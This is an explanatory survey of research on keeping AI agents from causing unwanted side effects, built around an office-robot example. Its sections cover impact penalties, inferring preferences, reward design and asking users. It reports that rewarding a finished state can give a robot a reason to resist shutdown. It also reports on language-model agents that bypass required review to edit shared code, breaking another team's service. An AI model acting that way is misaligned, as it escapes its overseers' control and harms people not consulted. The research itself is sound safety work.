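*F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task is *i*, and *N*_i(*s*) is the number of steps that task would take from state *s*. *D*(*s*) is 1 if the current task has just ended and 1 − γ otherwise, and β sets the importance of future tasks. Each future task is to reach a particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal.

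The second formula alone gives the robot a reason to stop people eating sushi, since it can't serve sushi that somebody has eaten. The third prevents this interference by replacing *V*_i(*s*) with a value that also depends on *s′*, the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing. If a task would take 5 steps from *s′* and 3 from the robot's current state, the formula uses 5, so the robot gains nothing from needing fewer steps. If the task would be impossible from *s′*, it adds nothing to the robot's reward, whatever the current state. When nothing is random, the third formula gives the robot the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

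The table gives the average number of faults per run in their tests. In the last column, the robot collects two coins and may wedge two boxes against walls on the way.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box cornered | Boxes wedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
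| Same, with a small neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

Here the researchers used the largest β that still let the robot do its task. A designer could find this value without knowing the user's wishes. The exact method ran out of memory with three coins and three boxes. The network could handle that size, but it left about one box wedged per run, compared with three for a robot with no extra reward.

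*Be Considerate* (2021) notes that the extra reward depends on the robot's own ability to do future tasks, so it may not count harm to other people's plans.

### Reading preferences from the room

A penalty on all change also discourages changes that people want. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) try to distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones without asking anyone. They reason that a room where people live already reflects what those people want. If a fragile vase stands intact in the middle of a busy floor, somebody has been walking around it, which suggests they don't want it broken.

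Their method, reward learning by simulating the past, looks for the preferences that best explain the room as the robot finds it:

```
p(s₀ | θ)  =  Σ over pasts ending in s₀ of
              p(s₋H) × Π_t π_t(a_t | s_t, θ) T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

θ_person   =  the θ with the largest p(s₀ | θ)

θ_final    =  θ_person + λ θ_task
```

Here *s*₀ is the room now and *s*₋H is the room *H* steps earlier. θ lists one weight for each feature, and the person's reward for a state is the weighted sum of its features. π_t is the chance that she takes action *a*_t if her weights are θ. Under the model, she nearly always takes an action that is much better than the rest, and chooses almost at random when the actions are about equally good. *T* gives the transition probabilities, as before. The robot then adds the inferred weights to those of its task, and λ sets the balance between the two.

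As a rough example, suppose a person in the office who doesn't mind dirt would cross the carpet on half her trips and leave a mark each time, while one who minds would never cross it. After five trips, the carpet is certain to be clean if she minds, but has only a 1/32 chance of being clean if she doesn't. If the robot initially thought both equally likely, seeing a clean carpet lowers the chance that she doesn't mind from 50% to 3%. The robot learns nothing from a clean carpet if nobody ever had a reason to cross it.

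Shah and colleagues compared the method with a penalty on changed features and with relative reachability, each with an inferred or stated task in a small simulated world:

| Test | Changed features | Relative reachability | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | pass | pass | pass |
| Leave a moving toy train alone | fail | pass | pass |
| Harvest apples, inferred from a basket of them | fail | fail | pass |
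| Use a battery to keep the train running, as told | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | pass |
| Same, without being told | fail | fail | pass |
| Avoid a vase the person never had to pass | pass | pass | fail |

The penalty on changed features led the robot to break the train to keep it in one place. The method that simulates the past gave no weight to the train's position, because no preference about it helped to explain the state of the room. This partly answers Krakovna and colleagues, who expected the method to cause interference because it starts from the state of the room, but the method has not been tried on their sushi test.

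In the last test, the person's route never came near the vase, so the unbroken vase was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through the vase. When the robot was unsure where she had started, it avoided the vase, because her shortest route from some possible starting points would have broken it.

The robot also must guess how long she has been acting. It learns little if its guess is too short, while a guess that is too long still lets it learn what to avoid but makes it underestimate what she wants done, because it infers that someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps didn't want them much. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that it may not be desirable for a robot to start picking apples when the user asked for something else.

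The original method needs a known model of the world, hand-written features, and few enough states to list. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed these requirements with a program that learns the features and how to run actions backwards. The program reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single state of an expert's performance. That is a good result for learning tasks, but learning what not to break is a different problem.

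### Attainable utility in a larger world

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation on SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building grey patterns or removing red ones. A score the agent never sees measures how far the green patterns end up from where they would have been without the agent.

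Learning 30 random goals would take too long in a world of this size, so the agent used only one. It explored at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number, and treated that number as a reward. It spent the next million steps learning to obtain this reward. In the last 3.9 million, it learned its task with the penalty, whose weight rose gradually to 0.1.

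The researchers compared the attainable-utility agent with four others on four tasks. Two had no penalty, one with the same learning method and one with a different method. A third used a cruder random goal, and the fourth was penalised for every cell that differed from its starting state. For each task, the researchers usually generated four sets of eight levels and trained each agent five times on each set. The figures compare the attainable-utility agent with the no-penalty agent that learned in the same way.

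| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | slightly higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% |

The agent that was penalised for every changed cell caused fewer side effects than the attainable-utility agent on the second and third tasks, but it earned less reward. On the last task, where cells changed by themselves, it usually earned nothing. So the more elaborate attainable-utility penalty was most useful in a world that changes by itself, much as in the sushi test.

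The size of the benefit is uncertain. In separate runs of the first task with the same settings, the penalty left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. The main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on. When every run used a new level, side effects tended to rise, though they stayed below those of the agent with no penalty. Raising the penalty's final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

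### Objections and replies

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) collect the main difficulties in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. Several concern using inaction as the baseline for measuring a robot's impact. If a robot driving a car on a motorway does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues had given a similar example in 2018, in which the robot isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car because the crash would have spilled it anyway. In 2020 they argued that a baseline is meant to describe what happens by default, whether or not it is safe, so that the robot isn't blamed for harm it didn't cause. That is a fair account of the baseline's purpose, but it doesn't solve the problem for a robot that is driving. Lindner and colleagues suggest having an expert write a safe default policy, which takes time and isn't always possible.

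Offsetting also remains unsolved. Krakovna and colleagues propose combining the inaction baseline with a task reward for every state in which the job stays done, so the office robot would keep earning points while the switch is off. Lindner and colleagues object that this reward might be large enough to make the robot ignore other harm, that some tasks have no finishing point, and that a robot which earns points after finishing has a reason to resist shutdown. They would instead use a map of causes and effects, which someone would have to supply, to identify what follows from reaching the goal. They would forbid the robot to undo only those effects, so it could shut door 2 but not turn the light back on.

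A third difficulty is that small actions can have large, meaningless effects. A robot that predicts the weather in detail would find that every step it takes changes next month's storms, so a strong penalty on change would keep it still. Lindner and colleagues would compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the robot's actions, rather than two exact futures. But Krakovna and colleagues want an exact comparison to handle cases such as a visitor who has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The robot should leave the visitor alone when that happens and still avoid breaking the vase itself the other 90% of the time. They admit that it's unclear how to make this comparison outside a simulator.

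Better baselines might solve these problems. The next one seems more basic, because it comes from not consulting the person. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for each kilogram of waste it releases. One reaction makes a little toxic waste and another makes a lot of oxygen, so the penalty is lower for the toxic one. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't fix this, since a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one still favours the toxic reaction. In the office example, relative reachability errs in both directions. It forbids the robot from dirtying a carpet, which the user may not care about, and allows it to shove a box of glass because the box can be put back.

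An attainable utility penalty could in principle distinguish side effects that matter to people from those that don't, but only if the designer chose extra goals that reflect what people value. The designer would then have to foresee what people value, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

Choosing the weight is also hard. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a designer could start with a high weight and lower it until the robot becomes useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the robot may go straight from doing nothing to doing harm. In the office, if a designer lowers the penalty per feature from 10, the robot takes the detour until the penalty reaches 7 and then dirties the carpet. Smaller steps wouldn't help, because no value in between gives the 8-step route.

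Finally, the penalty depends on how the designer describes the room. Suppose the model splits the carpet into four tiles and the short route crosses all of them. At 5 points per feature, the total penalty rises from 5 to 20 and the robot takes the detour, although the room itself is the same. The relative reachability penalty rises from 0.5 to 0.94. Krakovna and colleagues criticise question-asking methods for needing a list of features, which is indeed a burden on the designer. But a penalty that averages over states also depends on someone's choice of what makes two states different.

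The best argument for penalties is that learning from human feedback may generalise badly. Krakovna and colleagues doubt that feedback can teach a robot what to avoid in every new setting, and they expect a built-in penalty to be more reliable. They also suggest using both, starting with the penalty so that people have less to teach.

### A weight that adjusts itself

More recent work has applied the penalty to language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of attainable utility preservation but replace the extra goals with scores from other models, and adjust the weight as the system runs:

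```
choose the a with the largest   U(s,a) − λ_t × Σ_i | q_i(s,a) − q_i(s,a₀) |

then set   λ_{t+1}  =  λ_t + η (ℓ_t − α)
```

*U* is the main model's score for an action, *q*_i is the score from overseer *i*, and *a*₀ is a cautious default action. The loss ℓ_t is 0 if the action turned out harmless, 1 if it turned out harmful, and between 0 and 1 if it did partial harm. α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets how quickly the weight λ_t changes.

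They tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labels for actions that involve harm, deception or theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. Anthropic released both in autumn 2025, so they are about a year old. The results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps, were:

| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
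|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

The method kept violations close to the target, and with a 15% target it didn't reduce reward. It also deals with the problem of choosing a weight, since a designer can more easily name an acceptable rate of harm than a value for λ. But this isn't a test of penalising change in general. The overseers judged harm, honesty and fairness, and another model identified the violations. The default action was the one with the fewest violations, so it had no avoidable violations by definition.

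The weight also rises only after harm has happened. With the game's settings, η at 0.1 and α at 5%, each harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005. The effect of one complaint about the carpet therefore wears off after 19 days without another, and the robot may dirty it again. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method controls a long-run rate and suits rare catastrophes less well. It also needs prompt and accurate reports of harm, although they prove that it tolerates some noise and delay.

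### Letting answers override the penalty

Penalties and questions complement each other fairly well, because a penalty covers features that nobody has time to discuss, and the user's answers correct it where it is wrong. If the user says that a change is fine, the robot drops the penalty for it. If she forbids the change, the robot replaces the penalty with a constraint that no saving can outweigh.

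Suppose she has locked the carpet and freed door 2, and the robot hasn't asked about the boxes. With a penalty of 5 for each box, the route past box 1 totals 11 (6 steps plus the penalty) and the route around the boxes totals 8, so the robot leaves the boxes alone. With a penalty of 1, it pushes box 1 aside to save two steps. If both boxes stay locked, the robot takes the 8-step route and nobody has to choose a penalty. For things that might be valuable and that the robot could have asked about, the conservative assumption is better than a penalty.

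The penalty is more useful for details that would otherwise stop the robot from moving. If the model tracks scuffs on 200 squares of floor, the conservative robot can't move without permission. With a penalty of 0.1 per scuffed square, it can move but favours routes that scuff fewer squares. If the user then mentions that the floor by door 1 is new, the robot can lock those squares and keep the small penalty for the others.

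A penalty can also help the robot decide when to ask. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, especially when it conflicts with the reward for the task. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot tell the person when its task conflicts with the preferences it has inferred, and ask her for more information. The size of the penalty is a poor guide by itself, because smashing box 3 would incur a large penalty but the robot has no reason to smash it. It would be better to plan once with the penalty and once without, and compare the routes. In the office, a penalty of 10 makes the robot take 12 steps instead of 5, and the only unknown feature on the shorter route is the carpet. If the user doesn't mind dirt, asking her once saves the robot seven steps on every trip, whereas a robot with only a penalty would keep taking the detour.

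The robot could use the state of the room to estimate the probabilities that some of the question-choosing methods need. In the rough calculation above, the clean carpet implied a 3% chance that the user would allow dirt. Asking about the carpet would then save only 0.2 steps on average, while asking about door 2 would save 2 if she is as likely to allow that side effect as not, so the robot should ask about the door. Her answers may also be useful on other errands. Amodei and colleagues point out that side effects may be more alike across tasks than the tasks themselves are. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over the furniture.

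The robot should use these inferences only to choose its questions, because they can be wrong. For example, it might infer from a stained carpet that nobody minds another stain, when the user may dislike the first one but not have mentioned it yet.

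## Concerns missing from the model and people who were not asked

Questions and default penalties both depend on the robot's own list of features and its own predictions. Suppose the user has locked the carpet and the boxes and allowed the robot to open door 2, so the robot plans the 8-step walk around the boxes. A sound questioning method reports this policy as safe, because door 2 is the only thing in doubt that the policy changes, and she has freed it. The report can be wrong in four ways:

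| Gap | What happens on the walk | Why the robot still reports it as safe |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the feature | the robot leaves tracks in fresh varnish beside the boxes | no feature describes the floor's surface, so no constraint protects it |
| The model predicts the effect wrongly | the robot is wider than its model assumes and knocks box 1 | box 1 is locked, but the predicted path never touches it |
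| The person never thought of it | door 2 is a fire door, which the user forgot when she said yes | her permission covers the change |
| The person affected was not the one asked | a colleague is recording sound behind door 2 and needs it shut | the robot has only the user's answers |

The first three gaps each make a premise of the guarantee false. The fourth can occur even when every premise is true, because the guarantee covers only what the user minds. More questions about the listed features won't reveal the varnish or the robot's true width. A question that mentions the fire door might remind the user of it, and the colleague could say what he minds if the robot asked him.

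Saisubramanian and colleagues consider incomplete models inevitable. A designer includes everything the task requires in the model, but may leave out details that don't affect it. In their example, a robot has an accurate model of how long it takes to push a box, but no information about what pushing the box does to a rug. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) adds that a plan can have side effects that an inaccurate model fails to predict.

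### What happens to things the objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove how bad an omission can get. In their setting the world has *L* attributes, and the person wants more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so eventually one can rise only if another falls. The person can tell the robot about only *J* of them:

```
person's utility     U(s₁, …, s_L)         rises with every attribute
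what is possible     C(s₁, …, s_L) ≤ 0     C also rises with every attribute
robot's objective    Ũ                     depends on only J < L attributes
```

Each attribute has a minimum value, and the robot keeps raising Ũ as far as it can. If it settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from Ũ is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that Ũ includes.

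This becomes a disaster for the person when two conditions hold. The first is that, for any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. Optimising any incomplete objective then eventually brings her utility down to or below any given level. The first condition is also necessary, because without it the robot could pursue some incomplete objective to the limit and still keep returning to states that are good enough for her.

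Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. None of the four values can go below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the values start at 2, 4, 6 and 6, for a total of 18. A system that maximises the sum of only advertising revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 for each of those and 0 for the other two, so the total falls to about 14.1. The best possible total is 20, with 5 for each value.

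Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two repairs. If the robot holds every omitted attribute fixed, and its objective otherwise matches the person's utility, each gain it makes is a real gain for her. Alternatively, she can give it a new objective at regular intervals. Each time, she names the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is how much utility she gains per unit of resource. This is guaranteed to help, up to a point, if:

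- the robot lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one that she named (otherwise, in the worst case, she should switch it off immediately);
- it changes the world slowly enough that her choice of attributes still makes sense at the next update;
- it doesn't interfere with her ability to change the objective; and
- her utility and the resource limit have the usual shapes, with diminishing returns and no sudden jumps.

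The improvement stops when the most sensitive attributes are tied. If she uses both repairs and names the most and least sensitive attributes each time, the world converges to the best possible state. In the example, this means making trades, such as some well-being for revenue, until all four values are 5.

### Whether the result applies to answers about features

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the switch robot. Each of the robot's features has only two values, so none can get worse without limit, and the errand ends when the switch is off. The features also don't all compete for one resource, so the robot has no reason to move box 3. For features in the model, the conservative assumption also has the same effect as holding omitted attributes fixed.

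Features outside the model have no such protection, and the user's refusals can put them at more risk. If she had allowed the robot to dirty the carpet, it would have taken the 5-step route and avoided the varnish. Because she locked the carpet and the boxes, it crossed the varnish, the only surface nobody had told it about. A route that changes no feature in the model isn't necessarily less harmful than one that does.

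Repeated updating works for harm that builds up slowly, such as wheels wearing a groove in the floor over fifty errands, if the user looks at the floor now and then. It helps little with a box of glass, which may break on the first knock. The theorem also excludes the third gap, because it assumes that the person knows how much she values every attribute and is limited only in how many she can name.

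### Caution on ground the designer never considered

A robot may be able to notice that its environment is new even if its objective has no term for the new features. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what she wants, rather than as a definition of it. She chose the function because it produced good behaviour in the environments she had in mind, so it provides little evidence of what she wants regarding anything those environments lacked.

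The robot works out how likely each possible set of true weights *w* is, given the written weights *w̃*:

```
P(w | w̃)   ∝   P(w) × exp( β wᵀ φ̃ ) / Z(w)

route      =   the ξ with the largest   min over sampled w of  wᵀ φ(ξ)
```

φ̃ gives the average feature totals of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the designer's test environment, and φ(ξ) gives the totals for a route ξ. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. *Z*(*w*) adjusts for how well other written rewards would have scored under *w*. If two sets of weights differ only on something absent from the tests, the tests give no reason to prefer either. The robot samples some weights from this distribution and picks the route with the best worst case.

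Suppose the office robot's camera registers a glossy floor, but its designer tested the robot only on dull floors. The true weight on crossing a glossy patch might be +5, 0 or −10, and all three values fit the tests equally well. The 8-step route crosses one glossy patch and the detour crosses none.

| Weight on gloss | Around the boxes | Long detour |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | −3 | −12 |
| 0 | −8 | −12 |
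| −10 | −18 | −12 |
| Average | −9.7 | −12 |
| Worst case | **−18** | **−12** |

A robot that maximises the average crosses the varnish. One that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in Lavaland, a simulated grid in which a robot has to reach a target. The designer's test map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The new maps also included 5% lava, which the written reward didn't mention. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for lava and reliably avoided it, while a robot that took the reward literally might drive through it. In a harder version, the robot received only 50 numbers describing each square, with no indicator for lava, and still avoided the lava.

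The method did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so it could label a lava square as the target. A robot that reduces its camera image to a fixed list of features before it plans has the same problem, because it discards the evidence that something is new.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that taking the worst case separately at each step was more robust than taking it over the whole route. A single sampled set of weights then needs to assign a low reward to only one kind of terrain, instead of every kind at once.

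Planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the robot's inputs, and it fails if no such sum comes close to what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key. Asking them seems the best use of the method in the office. The robot can take the detour for now and ask, "May I cross the shiny part of the floor?", a question it could not have found by searching its list of features.

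### Teaching the robot a new feature

If the user sees the robot heading for something it has no feature for, she can push it away. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, give a procedure for turning that push into a new feature:

1. **Check whether the known features explain the push.** The robot assumes that people usually correct it towards paths with a higher reward, and estimates how well this push fits that pattern. If the fit is good, it adjusts the weights on its existing features.
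2. **Ask for feature traces.** If the fit is poor, the robot concludes that a feature is missing. The person then guides it several times from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak, for example from above a laptop to a comfortable distance away.
3. **Learn the feature.** A small neural network learns to give each position a value between 0 and 1 that falls along every trace.
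4. **Return to the push.** The robot adds the feature with a weight of zero, uses the original push to adjust the weight, and plans again.

Traces are efficient because every pair of positions in a trace counts as a comparison. Ten traces of 39 positions each give 7,410 comparisons. Another 90 come from treating all the starting points as equal and all the end points as equal.

Bobu and colleagues taught a real robot arm six features, including distance from a table and keeping a cup upright. Ten traces were enough for most features, and the learned values stayed accurate at positions far from the traces. Rewards using these features were more accurate than rewards learned from complete demonstrations. In simulation, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught features that were much closer to the experts' than to random ones.

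The researchers told those 12 people which features to teach. Someone who has just grabbed a robot's arm may know she dislikes what it is doing but not be able to identify why. Bobu and colleagues add that some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract to teach this way, and that constraints may be cumbersome to teach because they change abruptly. The office robot would therefore still have to ask the user where the limit is. It should treat the new feature as locked until she answers, and it has to search for relevant features again.

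The push also comes after the robot has started moving. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), an extended version of the same work, describes a method that lets a person teach features one at a time before the reward. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports that its method works better than feature traces when features are missing, though a simulated human who knew the correct reward gave all the feedback.

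If the user pushes the robot away from box 1, she may be worried about the box, the plant next to it or the wall behind. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, suggest that she move the objects instead. The robot repeats the same motion while she rearranges the scene until she finds the motion acceptable, so only the object she moved can explain the change. In their test, a cup that didn't matter stood beside a laptop that did. None of their models could distinguish the two when the researchers corrected the robot's motion, but one learned the right feature after they moved the laptop instead. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so nobody knows yet whether users would find this natural.

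### People the robot didn't ask

Even a user who has thought of everything can speak only for herself. *Be Considerate* proposes that the robot earn extra reward for leaving the room in a state that suits whoever uses it next:

```
reward at the last step  =  α₁ r₁(s, a, s′)  +  γ α₂ Σ_V P(V) V(s′)
```

Here *r*₁ is the robot's own reward and *s′* is the state it finishes in. Each *V* is a guess at how well somebody else could do from *s′*, and *P*(*V*) is the probability that the guess is right. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the robot's task and other people's plans, respectively.

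Suppose a colleague will walk to the printer after the robot has finished. It takes him 4 steps normally and 10 if the robot leaves box 1 in his way. If the user has permitted both routes and α₁ and γ are 1, the route past box 1 costs 6 + 10α₂ and the route around the boxes costs 8 + 4α₂. The robot goes around the boxes only if α₂ is above 1/3. Someone other than the colleague will probably choose α₂.

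In one of the paper's simulations, robots share a kitchen. A robot that ignores others leaves the fridge open and the food spoils, so the next cook can't make a salad. The future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues considers what the robot could do in the next cook's place. When the two had different abilities, it sometimes helped to consider what the cook could do.

Adding up everyone's prospects can hide harm to one person. An earlier version of *Be Considerate* notes that a robot that gets no credit for improving people's prospects overall might still do some harm and just enough good to balance it. That version also gives a formula that counts only the worst-off person, and another for people who are working at the same time as the robot. The second formula gives the robot a reason to return a shared tool as soon as it has finished with it, instead of carrying it around all day.

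*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways a robot's plan can interfere with another person. A goal side effect makes her goal impossible to reach. A policy side effect stops her usual way of reaching the goal from working, even though another way remains. The robot adds up the affected goals or policies, optionally weighted by how likely they are, and looks for the plan with the lowest total.

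The paper's example is a robot truck that leaves oil on every square it touches, which animals then can't cross. If it drives straight to its factory, it blocks all three of the animals' goals. If it cleans up three squares on the way, it blocks only one. The second plan has a policy score of 2, because a raccoon can still reach the fountain but has to find a new path. In the office, a box that blocks the colleague's usual way to the printer is a policy side effect if he can walk around it.

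Both methods need a list of the people who might be affected and what they might want to do. The risk is then leaving out a person rather than a feature. Omitting a person may be easier to avoid, since an office has a list of who works there.

A plan that leaves every goal within reach can still give someone a false belief, which researchers call an epistemic side effect. Suppose the user lets the robot push box 1 aside and switch off the light. The colleague comes back in the dark and trips over the box because he thinks the floor is clear. The robot had permission for both changes, but its model didn't include his beliefs about where the box was. Tracking everyone's beliefs about every object would make the model enormous. It would be easier for the robot to put the box back or tell people what it has moved.

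### When the absent party is a team

Software agents also affect people who aren't there to object. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) had two language-model agents work on separate tasks in a shared code repository. Each agent could edit only its own files and was supposed to send other changes through a reviewer. When the reviewer was unavailable, one agent often edited its own file to help the other, which the researchers call a favour. On some tasks, the obvious edit broke the service of a team that wasn't involved, although a safe alternative always existed.

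The researchers then penalised favours that harmed the absent team. The share of completed favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents granted favours on 70.5% of tasks instead of 77.5%, and the success rate of the agents needing help fell by the same amount. Each condition had 200 tasks, so the percentages convert into approximate counts:

| Condition | Favours | Harmful | Harmless | Requests that succeeded |
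|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 155 | 68 | 87 | 155 |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 107 | 141 |
| Feedback listing the edited files after an error | 165 | 42 | 123 | 166 |
| Feedback identifying the code that caused the harm | 174 | 36 | 138 | 167 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, but the agents granted 14 fewer favours overall. Most of the improvement came from safer edits: if the agents had granted 141 favours as carelessly as before, about 62 would have been harmful. Feedback that identified the faulty code prevented almost as much harm without reducing help, so it looks like the better choice where it is available.

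These tests used one model, with 20 runs per condition, and models differ a lot. Without any penalty, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did harm in at most 1.4% of its favours on such tasks in the main experiment, while the other three models did harm in 25% to 75%. More importantly, the researchers had tests that showed when the absent team's service broke. Neither a penalty nor feedback would protect a team whose needs nobody had written a test for.

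A stricter rule let agents edit only what their own task required. This eliminated favours, but an agent that needed help then had almost no way to finish. The rule resembles the conservative assumption, which has the same drawback.

### Signs that the list is incomplete

Some evidence of a missing feature or person turns up while the robot works:

- **A correction that no known feature explains.** This is the test that Bobu and colleagues use.
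- **Different answers in what looks like the same situation.** If the user allows door 2 on Monday and refuses on Tuesday, and the model has no difference between the two days, she may be responding to something it lacks. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that a robot can learn about side effects from feedback only if its description of each situation is detailed enough.
- **An unpredicted change.** Photographs from before and after a run may show tracks where the model predicted none.
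- **Sensor readings unlike any from testing**, such as the glossy floor.
- **An answer that mentions somebody else.** "Fine by me, but check with Maria" means that the robot has asked the wrong person.

The robot can also ask an open question, such as "Is there anything else in this room I should be careful with?" Asking two people separately gives a rough estimate of how many concerns are still missing. Suppose the user names eight, a colleague names six, and four are on both lists. Ecologists estimate an animal population from two catches by multiplying the sizes of the catches and dividing by the number of animals caught both times. Here that gives 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The two people named ten between them, so about two are missing. The true number is probably higher, because people tend to overlook the same things.

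A lack of such signs doesn't show that the list is complete, particularly before the first run. An honest report to the user should therefore avoid the bare word "safe", which could itself give her a false belief. For the 8-step walk, it could read:

> The planned route goes around the boxes and through door 2, which you said on Monday could be left open. The model predicts no change to the carpet, the boxes or the other doors. It does not track the floor's surface, noise, or who is in the next room. Nobody has checked its predictions against the real robot's movements near the boxes. You are the only person who has answered questions about this room.

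The user may know that someone varnished the floor this morning, and the third sentence gives her a reason to mention it.

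## Asking when the robot plans with a language model

Every method so far needs someone to write a list of features and a model of how actions change them. A robot that plans with a language model can work without either. Its software describes the room and the user's instruction in sentences, and the language model replies with a next step, such as "go through door 2". The language model can also predict side effects in words, and the user can answer the same way, for example "Yes, but not while Maria is recording."

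A language model helps most with side effects that nobody listed. Language models learn from a huge amount of text, some of it about fire doors, fresh varnish and people who need quiet. If the robot's camera picks up a sign on door 2, the model may flag that it is a fire door, which the user forgot when she said yes.

However, the robot no longer has an exact planner. The linear program can't return a policy that, according to its model, dirties a locked carpet. A language model instructed to "keep the carpet clean" will probably propose a route that keeps it clean, but nobody can prove that it always will.

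A designer can keep some of the advantages of both methods by having the language model suggest features and the linear program do the planning. Each suggested feature would join the unknown features and stay locked until the user freed it. But the planner would also need information about which actions change the new feature. For the varnish, someone would have to mark the shiny squares on the robot's map.

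### How KnowNo decides when to ask

A language model can sound as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, so the robot can't rely on the model's tone to decide when to ask. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) proposed a method for this problem, called KnowNo, in *Robots That Ask For Help*. In their main example, a user tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The robot should ask which bowl the user means, since the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire.

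KnowNo has four steps:

1. **List options.** The language model reads a description of the scene, the instruction and a few worked examples, and writes four different next steps, A to D. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. **Score them.** The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the system records the probability it gives each letter. Whole sentences would be harder to compare, because their probabilities depend on their length.
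3. **Drop the unlikely ones.** The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. **Act or ask.** If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, and she stops the robot if the right option isn't there. If the right answer is E, she tells the robot what to do.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into sets of answers with a known error rate. It needs *N* calibration cases, which are example situations where a person has marked the correct option, and an error rate ε that the designer will accept:

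```
score of case i    κ_i  =  1 − (probability the model gave the correct option)

cut-off            q̂    =  the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest score

options kept            =  those with probability ≥ 1 − q̂
```

With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 15%, the cut-off is the 85th smallest score, because 100 × 0.85 = 85. If new situations resemble the calibration cases, a new case's score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. So it has at least an 85% chance of being at or below the cut-off, in which case the correct option is kept.

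Suppose the 85th smallest score is 0.8, so the threshold is 0.2, and the model gives these probabilities in the office:

| Option | Probability |
|---|---|
| A. Cross the carpet | 0.45 |
| B. Push box 1 aside and open door 2 | 0.08 |
| C. Push box 2 aside and open door 2 | 0.05 |
| D. Walk around the boxes and open door 2 | 0.36 |
| E. An option not listed here | 0.06 |

A and D remain, so the robot asks whether to cross the carpet or walk around the boxes. If the model had done better on the calibration cases and the 85th smallest score had been 0.6, the threshold would be 0.4. Only A would remain, and the robot would cross the carpet without asking.

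### What KnowNo guarantees

Ren and colleagues prove that the robot completes at least a fraction 1 − ε of its tasks. The proof assumes that new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the person answers correctly, the text describes the objects accurately, and the robot can carry out the steps it chooses.

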